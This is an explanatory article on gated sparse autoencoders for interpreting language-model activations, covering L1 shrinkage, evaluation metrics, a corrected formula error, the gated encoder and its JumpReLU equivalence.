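# Gated Sparse Autoencoders

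## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is its quality measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into components a person can interpret. It is a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the gated SAE in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, because the usual way of training SAEs made the components come out too weak. The gated SAE modifies a 2023 design that they call the baseline SAE.

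### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector, which the next layer uses as input. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), studied about the smallest possible transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It had a single layer, and the paper examined that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 512 simple units called neurons. The MLP gives each token a vector of 512 numbers, one for each neuron.

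Interpreting a model one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. One neuron in the Anthropic model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An annotator scored a sample of neurons for interpretability on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got zero because the annotator could not even guess what it represented.

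One candidate explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could work. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction and store far more features than it has neurons. Because these directions overlap a little, an active feature makes others register faintly as well. This interference is rare if each feature is rarely active, and the network's nonlinear units can filter out much of what remains.

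Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real language models. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), some interpretable features also have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues are motivated by superposition, but they argue that accurately rewriting activations as a sum of a few interpretable parts is useful even if some of the model's computation works differently.

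### The baseline SAE

Suppose an activation vector x really is a sum of a few feature directions. Then one can try to write it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is a strength, zero or positive. M is larger than n, often many times larger, but for any given x nearly all the strengths are zero. The set of directions is the dictionary, and researchers in signal processing studied how to learn one from data long before language models existed. The problem is hard because even someone who already has the dictionary must work out M strengths from only n numbers. Sparsity makes this possible, and solving it exactly is still NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

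An SAE approximates the solution in one cheap pass. It has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which adds the directions back together:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder subtracts the offset b_dec from x and multiplies the difference by the matrix W_enc. This matrix has one row for each entry of f, so each entry of the result measures how far the shifted x points along that row. Adding b_enc gives the pre-activations, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. A negative entry in b_enc therefore sets a threshold that the measurement must exceed for the matching entry of f to be nonzero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of f, sums the scaled columns and adds b_dec back.

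Each entry of f corresponds to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which obscures the difference between the unit the SAE learned and the property the language model represents.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms that are more powerful than an SAE at finding the strengths. They chose the SAE partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that an iterative algorithm might be too powerful and recover features from the activations that the language model cannot access. An SAE finds the strengths with a single matrix followed by a ReLU, which is close to what the model's own MLP layers do.

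Before SAEs were used on language models, early versions from 2011 and 2014 worked directly on images and learned interpretable features such as edges, according to the short history in *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery. The two papers that did most to establish the method for language models came out within weeks of each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found their dictionary directions easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the original model. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model, and the baseline SAE of the gated paper borrows heavily from their recipe. That recipe is now outdated, as Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues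 at Anthropic have since described a setup with a learned threshold for each latent, using techniques that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in 2024.

The 2023 recipe trains the encoder and decoder together to minimise, averaged over many activation vectors,

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks in advance. A larger λ makes the SAE sparser but its reconstructions worse.

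The L1 penalty in this loss can be reduced without making the SAE any sparser. Halving the encoder's weights and its bias b_enc halves every activation, and doubling the length of every decoder column then keeps the reconstruction the same. The same latents are active, but the L1 term is half as large, and repeating the process pushes it towards zero. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every column of W_dec at length one. Rescaling the columns after each training step was enough, but they got a slightly lower loss by first removing the part of the gradient that would have changed a column's length. Anthropic's researchers later let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, which also prevents the problem. A replication of gated SAEs on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, used unconstrained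 lengths.

### Counting active latents: L0

The L1 term is a proxy for the number of active latents, which is what researchers care about. The L0 of an SAE is that number averaged over inputs. If an SAE with four latents produces the activations 0, 2.0, 0 and 0.5 on an input, its L0 on that input is 2 and the L1 norm of the activations is 2.5.

Gradient descent, which trains the SAE, adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when the weight moves slightly. It can't minimize L0 directly, because a slight change to a weight almost never changes the number of active latents. Changing an encoder weight slightly might turn the 2.0 into 2.01, but the count would still be two. The slope of L0 is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined where a latent switches on or off, because the count jumps by one there.

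L1 does have a usable slope, since it falls steadily as activations fall, and a latent is off when its activation reaches zero. But L1 penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so it pulls the activations of useful latents below their correct values, a bias called shrinkage.

### Measuring fidelity: loss recovered

Squared error measures how close x̂ is to x, but a reconstruction with a small error could still lose something the language model depends on. Bricken and colleagues therefore also replaced x with x̂ inside the model, ran the remaining layers as normal, and measured how well the model predicted text. They used cross-entropy loss (CE), which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next.

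Loss recovered puts the result on a scale between two reference runs. CE_clean is the loss of the untouched model, and CE_zero is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces x:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_clean) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

Suppose a hypothetical model has a clean loss of 3.0. Replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 5.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions raises it to 3.2. The SAE adds 0.2 to the loss, compared with 2.0 for zeros, so the loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/2.0, or 90%. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The same percentage can correspond to very different increases in loss at different places in a model, because zeroing the activations raises the loss much more in some places than in others.

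On this scale, the Anthropic SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%. Their largest, with 131,072 latents and a low L1 penalty, recovered 94.5%. They advised considerable caution about both numbers, partly because they expected a long tail of rare features, which would make each further percentage point require more latents than the last.

Neither L0 nor loss recovered measures whether a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score for quality, trying for instance the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. That score did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked, and some SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once scored better on it than much sparser ones. The researchers trusted human judgement most. One annotator scored neurons and latents without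 knowing which was which, and gave the median neuron a zero. Latents were scored over separate ranges of activation strength, and the median range got 12 out of 14. The gap is large, but it rests on one annotator, who was also an author, and on 162 latents and neurons in all.

### The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

An SAE can reconstruct its input better if it uses more latents, so low L0 trades off against high loss recovered, and neither number means much alone. Researchers therefore train several SAEs with different values of λ and plot L0 against loss recovered, with one point per SAE.

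Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the numbers behind their plots. Those below are for baseline SAEs with 196,608 latents each, trained at the same learning rate on the MLP output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google.

| λ | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 26.0 | 82.4% | 98.0% |
| 0.00004 | 38.3 | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| 0.00003 | 56.8 | 87.2% | 96.9% |
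| 0.00002 | 68.1 | 84.2% | 53.4% |
| 0.00001 | 321.1 | 90.3% | 56.8% |

In the first three rows, as expected, lowering λ activates more latents and improves the reconstructions. The last row has more than five times as many active latents as the middle row but recovers only about three more points of loss. The fourth row is a bad run, with more active latents than the row above it but less loss recovered.

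The Pareto frontier is the line through the runs that no other run beats on both measures at once, so the fourth row is not on it. A new design is a Pareto improvement when its frontier lies above the old one at every L0, meaning that it reconstructs better with the same number of active latents or, equivalently, needs fewer for the same fidelity. A single good point is weaker evidence, since lowering λ can always raise loss recovered. Comparing two designs at equal λ does not work either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the reconstruction term differently for their Gemma baseline SAEs than for their gated ones, so the same λ sets a different balance between reconstruction and sparsity in each.

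### Dead latents and resampling

The last column of the table relates to a practical problem in SAE training: dead latents, which almost never activate. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, ReLU always outputs zero and the latent gets no gradient that could revive it, so it takes up memory and contributes nothing. Of the 4,096 latents in the main Anthropic SAE, 168 did not fire once in 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches too small or the training too long.

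Their remedy was resampling, which gives dead latents a fresh start on inputs that the SAE handles badly. They did it four times, at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs, and draw one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss on that input.
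3. Rescale the drawn input to length one and make it the latent's new dictionary direction.
4. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set its bias to zero, so that at first it fires only weakly.
5. Clear the optimiser's stored statistics for the weights that have changed.

This resampling worked better than leaving the dead latents alone or restarting them at random, though it still made the loss spike, and doing it too often made training diverge. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for both baseline and gated SAEs. As an added precaution, they cut the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps.

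Even so, they found few patterns in the runs that lost latents. In several baseline runs on the MLP output of Gemma-7B's layer 27, fewer than 1% of the 196,608 latents were still in use at the end of training. Resampling also raised L0 and loss recovered partway through training, which made it hard to predict where an SAE trained with a given λ would fall on the plot.

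## Why does the L1 penalty make latents report values that are too small?

A latent's activation affects both terms of the baseline loss, the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. If the activation drops slightly below its correct value, the error barely grows, but the penalty falls in proportion to the drop. The loss is therefore lowest when every active latent's value is somewhat too small.

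### One latent under the penalty

Take an SAE with a single latent whose dictionary direction has length one. Suppose the activation vector is a times that direction, so a is the value the latent should have. If the latent outputs f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. Since f cannot be negative, the loss is lowest at f = 0 when a is below λ/2.

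With λ = 1 and a true value of 1, the correct output of 1 has no error but a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 1. An output of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75, and no other output does better. The same calculation for other true values gives:

| True value a | Best output when λ = 1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
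| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |

Every latent that stays active loses the same amount, 0.5, so weak activations lose a much larger share of their value than strong ones. Longer training does not remove this shrinkage, because the shrunken value is the minimum of the loss. The baseline encoder can reach that value exactly by aligning its row with the dictionary direction and setting its bias b_enc to −λ/2.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) published this derivation two months before the gated SAE appeared, and called the effect feature suppression. Its loss divides the squared error by the dimension d of the activation vector, which weakens the error term, so each active latent's value shrinks by λd/2. With the paper's experimental settings of λ = 0.002 and d = 512, that is about 0.51. The formula also predicts that the shrinkage does not depend on how often a feature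 occurs. When the feature is absent, a silent latent adds nothing to the loss, so the frequency only scales the loss without moving its minimum.

When several latents have orthogonal directions, the squared error splits into a separate term for each latent, and each latent's value shrinks by λ/2, as before. In a real SAE, dictionary directions overlap, so the formula is only approximate.

### The Lasso

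Statisticians knew about this bias long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of input variables. The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and pulls the others towards zero. The name refers to both effects, as it stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".

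For a fixed SAE dictionary, finding the activations that minimise the loss for a given x is a Lasso problem. The dictionary directions are the input variables, and the activations are the weights, which must also be non-negative. The bias therefore comes from the penalty itself, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe shrinkage as built into the Lasso.

Statisticians also commonly correct for this by using the Lasso only to choose the variables, then refitting their weights without the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test for shrinkage. They froze a trained SAE's dictionary and its set of active latents for each input, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. The values rose in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs, which keep the K largest pre-activations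 and need no penalty.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a network that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. Both SAEs had about four latents active per input. Refitting raised the L1 SAE's active values by 22.5% on average and cut its squared error by 91.2%. In the TopK SAE, the average value fell by only 0.05%, but refitting still cut the error by 64.8%. Much of the error in both SAEs must therefore come from encoders that set individual values too high or too low, so the 22.5% rise is better evidence of shrinkage than the drop in error. These results come from one very small synthetic model.

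### Detecting and estimating

Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the penalty can't simply be removed because the baseline encoder's output, f, does two jobs. It *detects* whether a latent is active, by being positive or zero, and its size *estimates* how strongly the latent is active.

The penalty is needed for detection, because without one the SAE would activate many latents on every input. Once a latent is on, estimating its value doesn't require a penalty, since the squared error alone is lowest at the correct value a.

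In the one-latent calculation, λ/2 is both the cut-off below which the latent outputs zero and the amount subtracted from every value above it. Only the cut-off makes the SAE sparser. An L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent regardless of its strength, would produce a cut-off without the subtraction. The best output would be a itself whenever a² exceeds λ, and zero otherwise, so with λ = 1 a true value of 10 would stay at 10. However, gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly.

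The baseline encoder uses one number per latent to determine both whether the latent is on and how strongly, so any penalty on that number also biases the estimate of strength. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the gated paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, co-author Rohin Shah said that the L1 penalty is needed for only one bit per latent, whether it is on or off. He described shrinkage as one of many biases that L1 introduces, and wanted to limit the penalty's influence as much as possible.

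### Measuring shrinkage: the relative reconstruction bias γ

The correct activations of a real SAE's latents are unknown, so researchers look for shrinkage in its outputs. Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and divided the length of each output by the length of its input. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

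These ratios are hard to interpret because an SAE without shrinkage can also produce outputs shorter than their inputs. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary has only the direction (1, 0). The best reconstruction is (3, 0), which has length 3, while the input has length 5. Stretching the output to (5, 0) would raise the squared error from 16 to 20. The latent's value of 3 is correct, and the output is short because the dictionary is missing a direction.

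Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore ask what single factor would improve the outputs most. Multiplying every output by c gives an average squared error of

c² · mean(‖x̂‖²) − 2c · mean(x̂·x) + mean(‖x‖²)

where x̂·x is the dot product of output and input. This is lowest at c = mean(x̂·x) / mean(‖x̂‖²). The relative reconstruction bias γ is the inverse of that factor:

γ = mean(‖x̂‖²) / mean(x̂·x)

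If x = 1 and x̂ = 0.5, then γ = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is half as large as it should be. If x = (3, 4) and x̂ = (3, 0), the squared length of x̂ and the dot product of x̂ and x are both 9, so γ = 1 and there is no shrinkage.

Training code doesn't usually record x̂·x. But the dot product equals half of ‖x̂‖² + ‖x‖² − ‖x̂ − x‖², and researchers commonly track all three of these. Substituting them gives

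γ = 2 · mean(‖x̂‖²) / [mean(‖x̂‖²) + mean(‖x‖²) − mean(‖x̂ − x‖²)]

When γ = 1, this rearranges to

mean(‖x̂‖²) = mean(‖x‖²) − mean(‖x̂ − x‖²)

The squared length of an unbiased SAE's outputs is therefore smaller than that of its inputs by the reconstruction error. In the example, the output's squared length is 9, which is the input's 25 minus the error of 16. An unbiased SAE can match the length of its inputs only if it has no reconstruction error.

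Large activations dominate γ because it averages squared lengths. If an SAE turns 1 into 0.5 on one input and 10 into 9.5 on another, γ over both inputs is 90.5 / 95.5, or about 0.95, even though the weaker activation was halved.

### The error in the first version

The formula for γ in the first version of the gated paper was wrong. It was

√( mean(‖x̂‖²) / [mean(‖x‖²) − mean(‖x̂ − x‖²)] )

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, tried the formula on x = 1 and x̂ = 0.5 in the Alignment Forum discussion. The answer should be 0.5, but the formula gives 1/√3, or about 0.58.

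Marks then noticed that the definition was wrong as well. It used the factor that scales the *input* closest to the output, and the paper treated this as the inverse of the factor that scales the output closest to the input. The two are inverses only when input and output point the same way. For input (3, 4) and output (3, 0), the first factor is 0.36, which indicates severe shrinkage, but the second is 1, so there is none. Almost any imperfect SAE would look shrunken by that definition, and Marks wondered why the paper's plot showed gated SAEs with no shrinkage at all.

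The plot came from the formula, which did not follow from the stated definition. Senthooran Rajamanoharan replied that he had meant the best factor for rescaling the output and had rearranged it incorrectly. In deriving the formula, he had also confused the SAE's actual error with the error that remains after the best rescaling.

The mistake had little effect on the results because the two formulas agree on whether an SAE shrinks its outputs. Both give exactly 1 when the squared length of the outputs equals that of the inputs minus the error, and both fall below 1 when the outputs are shorter than that. They also stay close together near 1. When the correct γ is 0.9, for example, the old formula gives about 0.905. The old formula always understated the shrinkage, which made the baseline SAEs look slightly better than they were. The redrawn plot still showed gated SAEs close to 1 and baseline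 SAEs below it. The conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), has the corrected definition and includes thanks to Marks.

### Rescaling latents after training

Wright and Sharkey's fix follows the Lasso remedy. They trained an SAE in the usual way, then multiplied each latent's activation by a scaling factor before it reached the decoder. They trained these factors on 100 million tokens, using only reconstruction error as the loss, and kept the encoder frozen so that the same latents fired on each input as before.

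They tested three main versions of the repair on squared error and perplexity, which measures how badly the language model predicts text. Replacing the model's activations with SAE outputs raises perplexity, and the last column gives the share of that rise each version undid, averaged over the six layers.

| What they retrained | Squared error | Perplexity rise undone |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factors only | 6.0% lower | 15.6% |
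| Scaling factors and decoder offset | 6.1% lower | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors and whole decoder | 8.8% lower | 24.1% |

After the last of these repairs, the length ratios in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. But three-quarters of the damage to the model's predictions remained, so most of the damage came from something a decoder-side repair could not fix.

The repair can't fully correct the shrinkage, because the penalty subtracts a constant from each activation and the repair multiplies them all by a single factor. If a latent outputs 0.5 when it should output 1, and 9.5 when it should output 10, the best factor is about 1.06. This corrects the strong activation almost perfectly but only raises the weak one to 0.53. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later tested a version of the repair that uses a learned shift as well as a factor.

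Wright and Sharkey also checked their derivation against the factors the SAEs learned in the version with the retrained decoder, mainly in layer 5. As predicted, weakly firing latents needed larger factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of activation strength. But the factor also rose with how often a latent fired (a correlation of 0.79), which the derivation does not predict. The one-latent calculation evidently omits something that matters in SAEs with thousands of overlapping latents.

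Gated Sparse Autoencoders suggests that activations may also be too low because of regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input makes the learned coefficient too small. A rare feature's latent picks up relatively more interference from neighbouring features, so its encoder row might learn to respond too weakly. This would happen even without an L1 penalty, and a fix that doesn't change the encoder cannot correct it.

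Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the broader objection that the L1 penalty may also have distorted the encoder and decoder directions, because it was applied while the SAE learned them. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and often occur together, each with strength 1. Two latents that match them exactly have activations of 1 and 1, an L1 sum of 2. If the two dictionary directions turn towards each other until they are 45 degrees apart, they can reconstruct the same vector with activations of about 0.77 each, a sum of 1.53. This lowers the L1 penalty, even though two latents are still active and the reconstruction is worse whenever only one of the features is present. Rescaling the activations can't correct the directions.

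Retraining the decoder could in principle correct its directions, but in Wright and Sharkey's experiment they hardly moved. The average cosine similarity between each direction before and after was 0.983, where 1 means no change. Retraining any part of the encoder made far more latents fire, because there was no longer a penalty to limit them. The encoder therefore has to be left unchanged, with any errors it learned under the penalty, for the SAE to remain sparse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found experimentally that correcting the magnitudes alone closed only a small part of the gap between baseline and gated SAEs.

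## How does the gated encoder separate whether a latent fires from how strongly?

The gated encoder computes two numbers for each latent, while the baseline encoder computes one. One of the two numbers determines whether the latent fires, and the other sets how strongly it fires if it does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not change the decoder.

### The gate path and the magnitude path

The gated encoder is

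f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The step function 1[… > 0] equals 1 where the number inside is positive and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The left factor is the gate path and the right factor is the magnitude path. Both start from the same shifted activation vector, x − b_dec.

Three made-up latents show how the paths combine:

| Latent | Gate pre-activation | Step | Magnitude pre-activation | ReLU | Activation |
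|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Latent B is off despite its large magnitude because its gate is closed. Latent C's gate is open, but the latent is off because the magnitude path gives zero. If latent A's gate pre-activation were 300 instead of 0.3, its activation would still be 1.5.

The design is modeled on gated linear units, neural-network layers that multiply one linear transformation of the input by another. In the original version, a sigmoid first maps one of the two to values between 0 and 1. A sigmoid gate in an SAE would let the gate's size affect the activation, since a gate of 0.9 would pass on more than a gate of 0.6. The sparsity penalty acts on the gate path, so the bias it introduces would also affect the activation.

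A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion proposed dropping the step function, keeping the ordinary ReLU encoder under the sparsity penalty and multiplying its output by a learned factor for each latent. The activation strengths would then still depend on values that the penalty has biased. With the step function, those values determine only whether each latent fires.

Conversations about k-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, also inspired part of the work. The algorithm alternates between choosing a few directions for each data point, with the dictionary fixed, and updating each direction together with its strengths, using only the data points that use it. Like the gated encoder, it separates the choice of directions from their strengths, but it has to run an iterative search for every new activation vector, while a gated SAE encodes the vector in one pass.

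### Sharing weights between the paths

An encoder with two full matrices is expensive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid most of the cost by making each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate:

row i of W_mag = exp(r_i) × row i of W_gate

Here r_i is a learned number for latent i, and these numbers together form the vector r_mag. Since exp(r_i) is always positive, the two rows point in the same direction. The paths can still differ in scale and bias.

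For an SAE with 131,072 latents on the MLP output of Gemma-7B, where each activation vector has 3,072 numbers, one full matrix holds about 403 million numbers (131,072 × 3,072). The baseline SAE has two such matrices, plus one bias for each latent and the offset b_dec.

| SAE | Parameters | Extra over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 805,440,512 | none |
| Gated, shared rows | 805,702,656 | 262,144 (0.03%) |
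| Gated, separate matrices | 1,208,224,768 | 402,784,256 (50%) |

With shared rows, the only added parameters are r_mag and b_mag, which have 131,072 entries each. Sharing also reduces computation, because both paths use the result of one matrix multiplication. The magnitude path only rescales that result and adds its own bias.

SAEs with separate matrices did slightly worse in the test that Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran on a one-layer model, even though separate matrices let an SAE detect a feature along one direction and measure its strength along another, which could help where features overlap.

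Because the two paths share weights, their separation is less complete than it appears in the two-path formula. The sparsity penalty acts on the gate path, including the rows of W_gate, and the magnitude path uses the directions of those same rows. The penalty directly affects every encoder parameter except r_mag and b_mag.

### The equivalent JumpReLU encoder

With shared rows, the two paths collapse into one linear layer followed by an unusual activation function. To see this for a single latent, let p be the projection, meaning the dot product of the latent's gate row with x − b_dec, and write ρ for exp(r_mag). The magnitude pre-activation is

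z = ρp + b_mag

The gate is open when p + b_gate > 0. Since ρ is positive, multiplying both sides by it doesn't change the condition:

ρp + ρ·b_gate > 0

But ρp is z − b_mag, so the gate is open exactly when

z > b_mag − ρ·b_gate

Call the right-hand side θ. The latent outputs ReLU(z) when z is above θ and zero otherwise, which is the definition of a JumpReLU with threshold θ:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = 1[z > θ] · ReLU(z)

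For positive θ, the output is zero up to the threshold and equals the input above it, so it jumps from zero to θ at the threshold. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney named the function in 2019, when they proposed it as a defence against adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to fool a network. The derivation needs the shared rows because, with separate matrices, the gate would depend on a projection other than z, and no threshold on z could reproduce it.

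If b_gate = −0.5, ρ = 2 and b_mag = 0.1, then θ = 0.1 − 2 × (−0.5) = 1.1. The last column below shows the output of an ordinary ReLU latent with the same slope and cutoff (p = 0.5).

| Projection p | Gate, p − 0.5 | Magnitude z, 2p + 0.1 | Gated output | ReLU output, 2(p − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

When both latents fire, their outputs differ by θ, which is 1.1. The ReLU latent can output any positive number, but the gated latent never outputs a value between 0 and 1.1.

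The architecture allows θ to be zero or negative. If b_mag were −1.4 in this example, θ would be −0.4, and a projection of 0.6 would open the gate while z was still −0.2. The ReLU would then set the cut-off and the gate would have no effect. At θ = 0 the jump also disappears. When an OpenAI researcher asked on the forum whether b_mag was still necessary, the answer was that fixing it at ρ·b_gate, the obvious choice, would turn the latent back into a ReLU, because θ would be 0.

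The equivalence also means that a trained gated encoder has one more parameter per latent than it needs. Doubling a gate row and its bias while halving ρ leaves the output unchanged. The scale of the gate row and bias matters only in training, where the penalty depends on the size of the gate pre-activations. A JumpReLU encoder needs only a row, a bias and a threshold per latent. Several of the same researchers later trained one directly in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Glen Taggart, working in parallel with the gated SAE team, had also found early gains from a similar jump, but he used a different loss that did not address the problems of L1.

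### Why a jump helps: a toy case

An appendix to the gated SAE paper, by co-author Neel Nanda, explains why a JumpReLU might suit superposed features better than a ReLU. In its example, the encoder direction has length one and the feature is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference from other features gives the input's projection onto the encoder direction a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the projection has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The latent should fire when the feature is present, with an activation equal to the projection.

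A ReLU latent outputs m(p − t) when p is above t and zero otherwise, so t is both the firing threshold and the origin for measuring strength. A JumpReLU latent has a separate origin d and outputs m(p − d) when p is above t. The table compares four settings, with firing rates calculated from the normal distribution.

| Latent | Fires when feature is absent | Output at p = 1.5 | Output at p = 2 | Output at p = 2.5 |
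|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, t = 0, m = 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ReLU, t = 1, m = 1 | 16% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ReLU, t = 1, m = 2 | 16% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| JumpReLU, t = 1, d = 0, m = 1 | 16% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

With its threshold at 0, the ReLU gives the right values but fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Moving the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16%, but the latent then misses the feature about 2% of the time, and 1 is subtracted from every output. Doubling the outputs corrects the average but exaggerates the differences, so a value of 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. The error is then p − 2, the same size as if the latent output 2 every time it fired. A multiplier of about 1.8 would lower the squared error by roughly a fifth, but no multiplier can eliminate the error.

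The JumpReLU has the same false alarms and misses as a ReLU with its threshold at 1, so the jump doesn't improve detection here, but it gives the correct value whenever the latent fires. A gated encoder reproduces this latent with b_gate = −1, ρ = 1 and b_mag = 0. In general θ = ρ(t − d), so the height of the jump depends on the distance between the threshold and the origin.

The authors did not test the appendix's toy model empirically and say that it "could be totally off", though they found it useful for building intuition. They chose its numbers for teaching and don't claim the values are optimal. A real feature would be present far less than half the time. They also don't know how common features with continuous strengths are. They guess that most features are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the strength records the model's confidence.

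Two of the other caveats are more serious. The toy example holds the encoder direction fixed, but a gated SAE learns its directions, and much of its advantage seems to come from learning better ones. The argument for a high threshold also depends on sparsity, not reconstruction. Firing on interference helps reconstruction, because the projection is nonzero on those inputs. Since the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to the magnitude path, it is unclear whether a gated SAE with an ordinary ReLU would need a high threshold at all.

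In real SAEs, strong activations of a latent often tend to have one clear meaning, while activations near zero are noisy, as with the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied. The authors use the toy example to speculate about why. A ReLU latent may end up with a low threshold, at which the feature is only sometimes present, because a higher threshold would distort its strong activations and L1 hardly penalises weak false alarms. A gated latent can have a threshold well above its origin, so the authors hope it will show less of this noise. They concede that deleting weak activations from a trained baseline SAE might also close part of its performance gap.

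### What the jump does to gradient-based attribution

The gated encoder uses a step function, which the attention heads and simple MLPs in a language model don't have. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention the worry that a more flexible encoder could fit the activations in ways that have little to do with the model's own computation. They saw no sign of this on held-out text or when people inspected the latents, but neither check tests whether the latents play a causal role in the model. They also note that the step function interferes with integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much an input contributed to an output.

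Activation patching measures a latent's effect directly. A researcher changes the latent's activation, runs the model again and compares the results. Doing this separately for every latent is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, but a single gradient can be misleading. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises F from 0 to 1, but F is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there gives an estimated effect of zero. The gradient can also underestimate the effect when a smooth function levels off. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the function rises by 0.993 but its slope at the end is only 0.034.

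Integrated gradients averages the slope over the path and multiplies it by the distance. In the example, F has slope 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct change.

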